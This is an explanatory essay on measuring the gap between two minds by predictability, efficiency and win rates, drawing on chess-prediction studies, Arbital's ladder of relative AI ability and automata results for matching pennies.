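# Predictability, efficiency and win probability as measures of the gap between two minds

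## Measuring a gap between minds by how they interact

A relational measure of the gap between two minds describes how they interact, without scoring each one separately. Such measures cover whether the weaker mind can predict what the stronger will do, whether it can find errors in the stronger mind's estimates or improve on its decisions, and how often it wins when the two compete. The minds can belong to any agents, meaning anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, an ape or a chess program.

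Interest in these measures comes partly from the question of whether a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at practically every intellectual task, would stand to humans as humans stand to chimpanzees. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI safety, has used this comparison in debate. The post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* explains its appeal by noting that humans are a bit like chimpanzees but substantially smarter, and control the future of chimpanzee life in a way that chimpanzees do not. Others think the comparison fails. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that the human lead in understanding and technology is a step from zero to one, which can happen only once.

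Directly comparing the distance from chimpanzee to human with the distance from human to AI would require a common scale, and nobody has one. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* notes that there are many cognitive tasks and many dimensions of ability, and "no good global metric for comparison across different organisms".

### A score for one agent and a relation between two

In 2007, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter made the best-known attempt at a universal scale, defining intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their definition scores each agent without reference to a second agent. The range includes every computable environment, and *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) points out that Legg and Hutter themselves conceded there were practical obstacles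 to turning the definition into a usable test.

Building a usable test would require choosing tasks and deciding how much each one counts. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) describe listing the types of cognitive task, weighting them, measuring a system on all of them and combining the results into one number. A system's intelligence might be 3.56 under one such model, but very different under another that is about as plausible. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also ask why humans should be the standard, when apes presumably have general intelligence too.

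Their argument is strong against measured distances but weaker against rankings. If one agent does at least as well as another on every type of task, and better on some, it ranks higher under any positive weights. Superintelligence is supposed to be such a case. Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry on a wiki that holds much of Yudkowsky's writing on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), describes a superintelligence as either better than all humans by a significant margin or at least perfect in every cognitive domain. So the order of chimpanzee, human and superintelligence might be the same under any positive weights. But the chimpanzee question is about the sizes of two gaps, which do depend on the weights.

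Comparing two agents by how they interact requires no weights. Suppose a novice who has been learning chess for a few weeks plays a grandmaster. One can ask whether she can predict his moves. If she leaves her queen where he can take it for nothing, she may well expect him to take it. Mostly she cannot predict his moves, and if she always could, she could play as well as he does. This reasoning is behind Vinge's principle, the claim that in a complex domain you cannot predict exactly what a more capable agent will do. Even though she cannot predict most of his moves, she can be nearly certain that he will win.

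One can also ask whether she can improve on the grandmaster's estimates and moves. If he judges that White stands slightly better and she has no reason to think his estimate too high or too low, he is epistemically efficient relative to her. If he moves a knight and she can't think of a move that would have served him better, he is instrumentally efficient relative to her. Finally, the two can play a hundred games and count how many she wins.

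Answering these questions doesn't require deciding how much chess matters to intelligence, and the same questions apply to other pairs of minds. If humans can predict some share of an AI's choices, and chimpanzees some share of humans' choices, the two shares are at least the same kind of measurement. But the answers about the novice hold only for chess, and chess can't measure the gap between chimpanzees and humans because chimpanzees don't play it.

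Relational measures have the further advantage that they can still work when the agent being tested is more capable than its examiners. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim imagines someone in 1970 who wants to track the progress of chess programs and has grandmasters grade the moves. This method would have worked for decades but failed by the late 1990s, because the moves grandmasters favour are not always the ones that win. Games between programs still show which program is better long after human graders have stopped being able to tell. Games against humans are less informative, because, as Manheim observes, a grandmaster who loses to an engine could not necessarily tell whether it was a bit better or vastly better.

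### A ladder of relative ability

In Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, Yudkowsky arranged relations of this sort into ordered levels. Each level describes how an AI compares, within one domain, with the people who operate or program it.

| Rung | How the AI compares with the humans | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | It can do nothing that they cannot | Computer chess in 1966, against a master |
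| Infrahuman | It is definitely weaker but has some surprising moves | Computer chess in 1986, against a master |
| Par-human | It wins some contests and loses others | Chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | It performs like an exceptionally able human | Computer chess just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | It always wins | Computer chess in 2006 |
| Efficient | Their advice adds nothing to its performance | Computer chess around 2016 |
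| Strongly superhuman | It is better by orders of magnitude, or wins in ways that shock them | Arithmetic at speed; the first signs in Go in 2017 |
| Optimal | Nothing could do better | Computer checkers in 2007 |

The dates are rough, and Arbital marks the one for efficiency as still needing a citation. In Go, a weaker player may start with extra stones on the board, so the number of stones measures the difference in skill. Masters had thought they were one or two stones below God, meaning perfect play. They revised this to three or four after playing a stronger opponent, the program AlphaGo from the AI company DeepMind.

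The rungs matter in practice because people should expect different things from an AI at each one. People facing a strictly infrahuman AI need not expect any of its tactics to surprise them. An infrahuman AI may surprise them with an individual tactic, but the overall result should not be a surprise. They can no longer count on winning against a par-human AI. A high-human AI will probably see any strategy that a human sees, and an efficient one will certainly see it. Even a large head start may not be enough to beat a strongly superhuman AI.

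The levels in the table are defined by different relations, not by increasing amounts of a single quantity. Surprise separates the bottom two levels, contests determine whether an AI is par-human or superhuman, and advice determines whether it is efficient. Optimality depends only on the limits of the domain, not on the humans. An AI therefore may not reach the levels in the table's order, and Arbital gives two examples. A person can learn perfect play in tic-tac-toe with a little practice, so a perfect program is optimal without being superhuman. An AI may also be strongly superhuman without being efficient. In a complicated game, it may play so well that it shocks the masters and still have strange weak spots, where it makes a move that any master can see is wrong.

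### Domains, rich domains and optimal play

A domain is a class of problems with a fixed set of available actions and a standard of success. Tic-tac-toe is one of the simplest examples. A careful child can learn optimal play, meaning performance that no agent could improve on. A superintelligence would draw against this child, and so would another child who played optimally, so the results of their games can't measure the gap between the superintelligence and a child.

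A gap between minds can be fully visible only in a rich domain, one too complex for the agents involved to play perfectly. *What is Vinge's principle?* treats richness as relative to a level of intelligence, so a domain is rich for you if you cannot make perfect decisions in it. The Alignment Forum entry *rich domain* adds the condition that the domain's known rules do not let us easily set firm limits on what could happen or what a player could achieve.

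Chess shows why the extra condition matters. *Logical game* distinguishes real-world chess from "logical" chess, in which the universe contains only the board and two players, and the rules are the laws of physics. Yudkowsky counts logical chess as not rich, and uses logical tic-tac-toe when an example has to be beyond dispute. That standard suits asking whether a clever machine could do something nobody had thought of. For comparing two players, the relevant test is whether they can play perfectly. Neither a novice nor a grandmaster can, so logical chess is already rich for both.

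A player in a real game of chess can do more than move pieces legally. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists other ways to win: annoy the opponent, bribe him with candy, drug him, switch the pieces while he looks away, or pay the referees. Allowing different actions creates a different domain, which can change how the same two agents compare. A superintelligence that can only draw at logical tic-tac-toe might sabotage the other player in a real game if it badly wanted to win.

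### Agents, domain, time and tools

A claim that an AI is superhuman is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the two agents, the domain, and the time and tools each agent has. Recent work on AI shows how much the result of a comparison can depend on each of these.

Comparisons between AI and humans usually leave the human side unspecified. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a critique of definitions of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human breadth), finds that claims to exceed "human" performance don't say which humans they mean, and that their apparent success rests on "quietly choosing a favorable reference class". Even the two Arbital entries differ, since the ladder compares an AI with its own operators and *Superintelligent* compares it with all humans. The choice of comparison group can reverse the conclusion. Goldfeder and colleagues note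 that Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess relative to other humans but not good at all relative to the best computers.

One remedy is to choose the human comparison group in advance. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and reporting what percentage of them the AI outperforms on each of ten cognitive faculties. This measure is clear, but a system that outperforms 99% of such a sample could still perform well below a specialist.

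Leaving out the domain misleads most when abilities are uneven, and those of current AI are so uneven that researchers call them "jagged". Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, describe leading models that perform at expert level on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that a single metric can hardly capture such abilities. Newer models are still uneven. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, solves extremely hard problems but, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. "Human-level" is a poor label for such a profile because it suggests a human balance of strengths, with conversation and arithmetic at about the same standard.

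Which agent is ahead can depend on how long they work. *PaperBench* (2025), a test of whether AI can replicate published AI research, ran OpenAI's o1, a model long since overtaken by newer ones, for 36 hours and compared its progress with that of human researchers. The model took an early lead by writing a lot of code quickly, but mostly stopped improving after the first hour. The humans started slowly, perhaps because they were still digesting the paper, and pulled ahead after 24 hours. The hours weren't quite comparable, since the humans worked part-time within a four-week window and could think or sleep between sessions.

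A model's tools include its harness, the software that passes it information and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that, at the same effort setting, the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which let it carry forward notes of its own choosing, and 98.6% with a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. About five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar jump for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With the two settings on, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

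Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its tools, because that is what people use. They admit the awkward result that a model's intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. At a minimum, they require that the humans in the comparison get the same tools as the AI. It is hard to compare two minds without this condition, because a novice with a chess engine on her phone will beat a grandmaster and find mistakes in his moves.

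## Whether a weaker mind can predict a stronger one

### From an unwritable story to a principle

Vinge's principle is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. His story "Bookworm, Run!" appeared in the magazine *Analog* in March 1966, according to Author Wars' *Bookworm, Run!*. Its hero is a chimpanzee that has gone through what the reviewer Leggiere calls "brain acceleration experiments". Vinge thought the important story would be the sequel, about the first human with amplified intelligence, but he never wrote it. He did once try something similar and sent it to John Campbell, *Analog*'s editor. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* reproduces Vinge's account of the rejection letter, which began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

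A writer can imagine a chimpanzee becoming as clever as a human because the writer knows from experience what human cleverness is like, but no writer has experienced being much cleverer than any human.

In the Lightspeed interview *Vernor Vinge*, Vinge recalled telling an AI conference in 1982 that whatever followed superhuman intelligence would be "fundamentally unintelligible". He said that if you brought Mark Twain into the present, you could explain it to him in a day or two, but you could never explain it to a goldfish. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that science fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". He was milder in his notes for a later talk, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), where he described what lies beyond as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before".

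Yudkowsky's formulation is narrower than any of these. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the claim to exact moves in domains "complicated enough that perfect play is not possible". It leaves open how much else a weaker mind might know about a stronger one, though Arbital explicitly rejects the view that we can know nothing about minds smarter than ours.

The narrower claim also suits contests better than fiction. An author can spend a month on a decision the character makes in a second, and can decide in advance which plan will succeed. Both advantages help an author write a character who seems cleverer than the author is. A chess player has neither, because time is limited and the rules determine who wins.

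### The argument and its premises

For chess, the argument runs as follows.

1. If you could predict the move that a better player would make in every position, you could make that move yourself.
2. If you always made the better player's moves, you would play as well as the better player.
3. You do not play as well as the better player, so you cannot predict that player's move in every position.

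The argument assumes that the weaker agent can carry out the action it predicts. Anyone can move a chess piece, but a tennis spectator may know exactly where a champion will serve and still be unable to hit that serve. A much better player may therefore be entirely predictable where strength or dexterity decides the result.

The predictions must also cover the positions you will reach in your own games. A fan who has memorised a champion's past games may still be unable to predict the champion's moves in a new one.

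Whether a weaker mind can predict a stronger one also depends on how much time it has. A reader commenting on Arbital's entry asks whether we could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through all its computations on paper. Deep Blue was IBM's chess computer, which in 1997 became the first to beat a reigning world champion in a match. Predicting its moves this way is possible in principle, but anyone who did it could also play as well as Deep Blue, though extremely slowly. Being able to predict its moves exactly would therefore still mean being able to play as well. Arbital's statement also excludes predictions made with a machine's help.

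If slowness were the only obstacle to prediction, the stronger mind would have what Vinge called "weak superhumanity": it would be like ours but run much faster. He contrasted this with a "strong" kind that speed alone would not produce, and asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. A dog could not follow Deep Blue's program on paper even with unlimited time.

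Someone who copies a player's moves plays as well as that player if the moves alone determine the result, as in chess. Copying may not be enough when opponents also respond to who is making the moves. For example, a poker player with a reputation for caution can succeed with a bluff that would fail for a copyist with no reputation.

The argument shows only that you can't predict *every* move of a better player. You might still predict nearly all of them. If you predict each move with 95% accuracy, and your successes are independent, your chance of predicting all 40 of a player's moves in a game is 0.95^40, or about 13%. On average, you would miss two moves per game. Playing your predicted moves would do no harm if both misses were routine choices between equally good moves, but you would lose if one of them was the only move that saved the game.

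Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, uses the same multiplication to work out which lines of play are hard to find. In this model, the chance of finding the best move depends on how much better it is than the second-best:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀))

Here Δ is the difference between the two moves as a chess engine scores them, in hundredths of a pawn, and Δ₀ is the smallest difference the player can readily detect. Barthelemy sets Δ₀ at about 100 for beginners and 10 for experts. When the best move is better by a pawn, a beginner finds it 73% of the time and an expert almost always. When it is better by a fifth of a pawn, a beginner finds it 55% of the time and an expert 88%.

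Predicting an opponent who always plays the best move is the same task as finding that move. Barthelemy applied the model to 100 games from the 2023 World Rapid Championship, looking eight half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn). The average for beginners corresponds to a chance of roughly 1 in 64 to 1 in 128 of finding the whole sequence. Experts usually did better than 1 in 16 in the middle of the game. The players are simulated and choose between only two moves at a time, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern. A weaker player can predict a stronger one's obvious moves nearly as well as anyone can, but falls behind on close decisions.

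The principle doesn't apply when both players know optimal play, as in tic-tac-toe, because neither is stronger. Exact prediction can still fail in that case, since several moves may be equally good and a player may not know which corner a perfect opponent will choose.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew it would try to win and had good reason to expect it to succeed. Arbital calls this Vingean uncertainty, in which believing an agent to be more capable makes us less confident of its next action and more confident of the outcome it will reach. *Seq Rerun Expected Creative Surprises*, a summary of an earlier post by Yudkowsky, describes a "weird balance" between unpredictable actions and predictable outcomes.

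It may seem odd to be sure of a game's result without being sure of the moves that produce it. Arbital makes this precise with a thought experiment. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, you assign a probability to every legal move. You can do this without knowing any chess. If there are 20 legal moves and you give each one 5%, your probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that moves you rate at 5% are played 5% of the time. The thought experiment then adds a second machine, RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random according to your probabilities.

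In any position, you assign the same probabilities to Deep Blue's next move as to RandomBlue's. Yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and, if you are a decent player, to beat RandomBlue. Your beliefs about who will win therefore include information that is missing from your probabilities for single moves.

You also have a belief about how Deep Blue selects its moves. Suppose you give a 2% chance to a move that lets you take a knight for nothing, and the machine plays it. If the machine is RandomBlue, it drew a bad move by chance, and you should take the knight and expect to win sooner. If it is Deep Blue, it rated the move above every alternative, including the moves you thought were best. Those other moves could all be worse than you believed. More probably, this one is much better than you believed, and you should look for the trap and expect the rest of the game to go worse for you.

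The same surprising move, given the same probability beforehand, supports opposite conclusions. Which to draw depends on whether you trust the machine to choose well, a relation close to instrumental efficiency. That trust needs other evidence, such as Deep Blue's past results. Against an unknown opponent, you'd have to weigh the possibility of a trap against that of a blunder. A sacrifice is weaker evidence of a plan when the position is otherwise hopeless than when it is comfortable.

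The two machines differ only because your computing power is limited. If it were unlimited, you could work out Deep Blue's choice in every position. Your probabilities would then all be 0 or 1, and RandomBlue would play exactly as Deep Blue does.

We can sometimes recognise a capable agent without even knowing its goal. Arbital's example is a huge alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. We could infer that its builders were good at moving energy around, and perhaps that they were far more intelligent than us, even if we had no idea what the energy was for.

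### Unpredictability without intelligence

Nobody can predict a fair coin's next toss, so unpredictability alone doesn't show that something is smarter than you. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents unpredictability as a formal impossibility result for AI safety, and opens with a remark by Yudkowsky that the creative unpredictability of intelligence differs from the noise of a random number generator. The practical difference is that an intelligent agent can reliably bring about a particular result even when its actions are unpredictable, while a coin can't.

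Some physical systems are unpredictable to any mind. AI Impacts works through an idealised game of pinball, in which a ball bounces between three round disks with a radius of 2 cm, set 5 cm apart. If the ball's position is slightly off when it reaches a disk, the disk's curve sends it in a slightly wrong direction, and the error in position grows about fivefold by the time the ball reaches the next disk. After 12 bounces, the error has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. An initial error the width of an atom is then 2.4 cm, which is larger than a disk's radius, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disk.

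More thought does not help predict a pinball's path, because the rules are simple and the missing information is finer than anyone can measure. AI Impacts allows that a superintelligence with better cameras might beat us at predicting the ball after eight bounces, but by the twelfth it would do no better than we do. Predicting the ball's path therefore can't measure the gap between two very capable predictors. Professional pinball players use their skill to keep the ball out of the chaotic region, by catching it with the flippers and aiming for ramps where they know what it will do.

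A program can surprise people while being worse than they are. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes an AI that searches among options that humans have difficulty handling, and whose strategies may be both hard to foresee and bad. Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about AI doing something surprising fit this description. Telling such a program from a superior one requires looking at how well its surprising strategies work.

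### Strategies the weaker mind would not recognise

In chess, a weaker player can list all the legal moves, and the stronger player's choice will be on the list. In richer domains, the weaker mind may not have thought of the winning option. Strong uncontainability means that an agent uses strategies the weaker mind would not recognise as successful even if shown them in advance.

Arbital gives the example of someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. That person would understand running cold river water over the walls, but would not understand a sketch of an air conditioner unless somebody explained it or switched one on, because seeing why it works requires facts about the world that nobody knew at the time.

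The air conditioner example shows that such strategies exist, but it is a poor example of a gap between *minds*. People in the eleventh century presumably had brains much like ours and could have learned how an air conditioner works. They lacked side information, meaning information that one agent has and the other was never given. The same is true of Vinge's Mark Twain, who needs only a couple of days of explanation. The goldfish is different because no explanation would help it. A test for a gap in ability rather than knowledge would therefore give the weaker agent the missing facts before checking whether it can see that the strategy will work.

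### Whether strong players predict weak ones

We might expect a stronger mind to predict a weaker one more easily than the reverse, as when a grandmaster foresees a novice's moves. Chess allows a large-scale test of this, because websites have recorded an enormous number of human games and chess programs are far stronger than the people who played them.

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) used games from the free website Lichess, where each player's rating rises with wins and falls with losses. They sorted games into nine groups by rating, from 1100 to 1900, and drew 10,000 games from each. They discarded the first ten half-moves of every game, since players often memorise openings, and any move by a player with under 30 seconds left. This left about 500,000 positions per group. In each position, a program had to predict the human's move. An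 average turn has more than 30 legal moves (*Modeling the Centaur*, 2024), so random guessing would succeed about 3% of the time.

Strong chess programs predicted human moves much better than chance, but not well. Versions of Stockfish, then the reigning computer champion, matched between 33% and 41% of human moves, depending on how many half-moves ahead they could search. All of them matched strong humans more often than weak ones. Reducing the search made Stockfish easier to beat without making its play more human, and the strongest version was the best at predicting even fairly weak players. Leela, an engine that learned chess by playing against itself, matched 46%.

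McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained the type of network Leela uses to predict human moves instead of winning moves. They trained nine models, one for each rating group, on 12 million human games each. The models, called Maia, correctly predicted between 46% and 52.9% of moves, and each was most accurate for players near the level it was trained on. Adding a search of future moves, which is essential to Leela's strength, lowered Maia's accuracy by five to ten percentage points.

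Stockfish and Leela chose the best move they could find, and the researchers counted how often the human had chosen the same one. These results don't show that stronger minds are bad at predicting weaker ones, because neither engine was trying to predict the human's move. The count is also the same in both directions, so it can't be used to tell which player is stronger. If Stockfish picks the same move as a human in 41% of positions, then a human who guesses that Stockfish will play the move she would play is also right 41% of the time.

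Unpredictability can even be a misleading sign of strength. The weakest version of Leela in the study, from early in its training, never matched more than 26.3% of human moves in any group. A human relying on her own judgment would find this version much harder to predict than the strongest one, but she would have a far better chance of beating it. This is a measured example of the weak but unpredictable program that Arbital describes.

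The study shows that playing strength alone doesn't enable a player to predict weaker players. The predictor also needs a model of those players. Theorems can establish how much additional capacity such modelling takes for some simple games, but the chess studies do not measure it.

### Prediction across skill levels

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) came closer to comparing the two directions in *Maia-2*. They tested models of weak players on strong players' moves and models of strong players on weak players' moves, along with a new model that takes both players' ratings as input. The table gives the percentage of human moves that each program matched. "Skilled" players have ratings up to 1600, "advanced" players between 1600 and 2000, and "masters" above 2000.

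| Program | Skilled | Advanced | Master |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, searching 15 half-moves ahead | 36.9 | 39.8 | 44.6 |
| Strongest Leela | 40.0 | 44.3 | 47.8 |
| Maia, from 1100-rated players | 51.5 | 49.1 | 45.9 |
| Maia, from 1900-rated players | 48.5 | 52.3 | 53.2 |
| Maia-2 | 51.7 | 54.2 | 53.9 |

The model of 1100-rated players matched 45.9% of the masters' moves, and the model of 1900-rated players matched 48.5% of the skilled players' moves. Predicting weaker players was therefore easier than predicting stronger ones, but by less than three points. The asymmetry is larger in how much accuracy drops with the wrong model. Switching from the 1900 model to the 1100 model loses over seven points for masters, while the opposite switch loses three for skilled players. This is some evidence that stronger players predict weaker ones better than the reverse, but it is indirect because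 the models imitate players and no actual player was asked to predict another's moves.

The differences are small partly because players of very different strength mostly choose the same moves. When Tang and colleagues changed the rating they gave Maia-2 for the player to move, its predicted move changed in at most 22% of positions. The ratings run from beginners to players above 2000. They note that a player rated 200 points higher already wins about 75% of the time, so across the full range the stronger player would win almost every game.

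Even the best possible predictor would score below 100%, because, as Tang and colleagues point out, the same player won't always make the same move when facing the same position twice. A score of 54% is therefore closer to the best possible score than it looks, though we don't know how much closer. Comparing the share of human choices that chimpanzees can predict with the share of an AI's choices that humans can predict would require adjusting each share for how well guessing does in that domain and how consistently the predicted agent behaves.

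### Newer models of human play

Prediction of human moves has improved slowly since then. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which correctly predicted 57.1% of moves on a test of 884,049 positions from fast online games. On the same test, Maia-2 scored 52.0% and the best earlier system, Allie, scored 55.9%. GPT-3.5, an old general-purpose language model, beat Maia-2 with 53.7%, although it had the advantage of seeing each game's earlier moves. At Maia-3's rate, the chance of predicting 40 moves in a row would be about one in five billion if successes were independent.

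Knowing who is playing improves move prediction only a little. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) reports that further training on one player's games improved Maia-2's average accuracy by 0.5%. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) found a similarly small gain from simple retraining on limited data, and a larger one from a method that starts from the profiles of well-documented players.

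A strong engine's calculations help predict the moves of the strongest human players. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) took the 16 moves that Maia-3 ranked as most likely in each position, had Stockfish evaluate them, and trained a small network to adjust Maia-3's probabilities using the results. This raised prediction accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1% on fast games by humans rated above 3000. The improvement was greatest when Maia-3's top-ranked move had a tactical flaw and the human avoided it. These players apparently see many of the same refutations that Stockfish finds, so an engine's evaluations are good evidence of what they will play.

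The group has only 105 players, and Carlson had to exclude many accounts that belonged to engines or that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules. Improvements below 2800 were tiny, but Carlson gave the network Stockfish's evaluations for few of those players' games, so the results don't show that calculation matters less to them. The result still fits the earlier finding that search made Maia worse. Search helps when the predictor uses it as evidence about what a strong human will notice, but hurts when it pulls the prediction towards the best move.

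Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, examined the internal state of the chess network Maia-2 to see how it predicts a weak player's mistakes. They collected more than a million positions in which it predicts a blunder from low-rated players and the best move from high-rated ones. To test whether a low rating makes the network fail to represent what matters on the board, they trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, in its internal state. The classifiers were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy hardly varied with the rating.

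Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the network's final layer, which converts its internal state into a move. In the lowest rating band, the share of positions in which it chose the best move rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The internal state evidently contained the information needed for the good move even when the network was predicting the blunder.

This suggests that a stronger mind could predict a weaker one by representing the whole position and leaving out of its prediction whatever the weaker player would overlook. A weaker mind can't predict a stronger one this way, because it would have to add considerations it doesn't have. But Maia-2 is a single small network, and a real novice may blunder because she never saw the threat. The experiment also means that bad moves are uncertain evidence of a weak mind, because a system that predicts or imitates a novice can contain much of what it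 would need to play better.

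## How much more capacity it takes to out-predict an opponent

A stronger player needs a model of a weaker player's behavior to predict it. Nobody knows how large the best model of a chess player would have to be, but mathematicians have worked out how much memory prediction takes in one very simple game.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin at the same time. The predictor wins the round if the sides match, and the evader wins if they differ. They usually play many rounds.

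The predictor wins a round if and only if she guesses what the evader will show, so her win rate equals her accuracy. In chess the two can differ widely. Stockfish matched at most 41% of human moves, but it can beat practically any human.

An evader who shows heads or tails at random, with equal chances each round, wins half the rounds on average whatever the predictor does. If both players do this, neither can do better by changing strategy. That makes the pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium, and it is the only one in matching pennies.

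### Players with a fixed memory

A finite automaton is a player with a fixed number of states. Each state determines which side of the coin the player shows and which state it moves to after seeing what the opponent showed. The player remembers nothing from earlier rounds except its current state, so the number of states measures its memory.

Suppose an evader has two states, one for heads and one for tails. It starts with heads, keeps the same side after a win and changes sides after a loss. A predictor that also starts with heads and then alternates will beat this "switcher" in every round, because each loss makes the switcher change sides.

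Now suppose the predictor might instead be facing an evader that always shows heads. Three states are enough to find out which it is and beat it:

- In state 1, the predictor shows heads. Either evader starts with heads, so the predictor wins and moves to state 2.
- In state 2, it shows tails. If it wins, it is facing the switcher and returns to state 1. If it loses, it moves to state 3.
- In state 3, it shows heads for ever.

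This predictor loses at most one round. Two states would be too few, because after winning with heads the predictor has to show heads again against one evader and tails against the other, and a single state for heads can't distinguish the two cases.

The number of states a predictor needs against an evader with k states depends on how much of the evader's design is known beforehand. If the complete design is known, including the starting state, k states are enough, because the predictor can run a copy of the evader and show whatever the copy shows. If everything except the starting state is known, k² states are enough. Makarov (2020) gives the proof, which he calls folklore, in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*. The predictor contains k copies of the evader, one for each possible starting state. It follows one copy until it loses a round, then switches to the next copy, in the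 state the evader would now be in if it had started from that copy's starting state.

If the predictor knows only how many states the evader has, there are many more possibilities. There are 128 ways to build a two-state evader and about 2 × 10⁵⁹ ways to build one with 20 states.

### Why a larger memory may gain almost nothing

Ben-Porath (1993) proved in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* that even a much larger memory can be nearly useless here. If the predictor's number of states grows more slowly than exponentially with k, its long-run win rate against the best k-state evader approaches one half as k increases. This holds even for a predictor with k¹⁰⁰ states.

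In the proof, which Ben-Porath (1991) also set out in a working paper of the same title, the evader defends itself by flipping a coin k times before the match and recording the results, using one state for each flip. It then shows this sequence over and over.

At the start of each repetition of the sequence, the predictor's only memory is its current state. From any given state, it is guessing coin flips, and the chance that clearly more than half of its guesses are right shrinks exponentially as k grows. A predictor with m states has m such chances. Unless m also grows exponentially, the chance that any of its states predicts the sequence well goes to zero.

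We can also count bits. The sequence contains k bits of information, and a predictor with m states can carry at most log₂ m bits from one repetition to the next. It has to guess the rest. If e is the share of its guesses that are wrong, then

h(e) ≥ 1 − (log₂ m)/k,

where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability e. This sets a ceiling on the win rate of a predictor with k² states:

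| Evader's states | Predictor's states | Bits the predictor can hold | Ceiling on its win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | 8.6 of 20 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 20 of 1,000 | 58% |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 40 of 1 million | 50.4% |

Ben-Porath's theorem describes what happens as k grows without limit, so it doesn't rule out a large advantage for a predictor with 400 states over an evader with 20. Against an evader with a million states, a predictor with the square of that number gains almost nothing from the extra states.

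### How much memory is enough

Neyman and Spencer (2008) found in *Complexity and Effective Prediction* that a predictor needs about 2ᵏ states to win nearly every round against an evader with k states. For k = 20, that is about 1.05 million. Each state added to the evader therefore doubles the number of states the predictor needs.

Their predictor holds a long list of random sequences, each slightly longer than k rounds, and tries them as guesses one after another. During each sequence, an evader with k states must return to a state it has already been in. If the predictor has won nearly every round since the evader's earlier visit to that state, it goes back to the guess it made then and repeats its guesses from there. The evader then repeats its moves too, so the predictor keeps winning nearly every round. A random sequence has roughly a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of predicting about k moves, so the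 list needs roughly 2ᵏ sequences.

Neyman and Spencer note that a predictor with about 1.999ᵏ states already wins almost every round when k is large, so there is no sudden jump at 2ᵏ. Their paper left open how well a predictor can do with a much smaller, but still exponential, number of states. Games with more options require more states. Rock-paper-scissors requires about 3ᵏ, or 3.5 billion states against a 20-state player.

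Neyman and Spencer's predictor chooses its list at random before the match and succeeds with high probability. Makarov showed that a single fixed automaton can beat every k-state evader, winning all but a finite number of rounds. Ben-Porath had already described a machine that could do this by testing every possible evader design in turn, but for k = 20 it would have about 5 × 10⁶⁰ states. The number of states in Makarov's automaton is only 2ᵏ times a polynomial in k.

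The predictor needs less capacity because it can ignore most of the evader's design. Once the predictor is winning every round, what the evader would do after a win no longer matters. The 128 two-state evaders can produce only six sequences while losing: all heads, all tails, alternation starting with heads, alternation starting with tails, one heads followed by tails forever, and one tails followed by heads forever. For 20 states, the 2 × 10⁵⁹ designs produce fewer than 84 million losing sequences.

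The predictor can try one sequence until it fails and then try the next, but a bad order can make it keep losing. Suppose a predictor tries "always heads", "always tails" and "alternate, starting with heads", in that order, and starts again after the third fails. It faces a two-state evader that shows heads only in the round after it has lost with tails. A predictor that kept alternating would beat this evader in every round after the first. But each time this predictor begins to alternate, the evader is showing tails, so the predictor loses at once and moves on. It wins one round in four, which is worse than guessing. Makarov solves this by including each sequence many times and shuffling them all. He proves that a random shuffle is so unlikely to fail against any given evader that at least one order must work against all of them.

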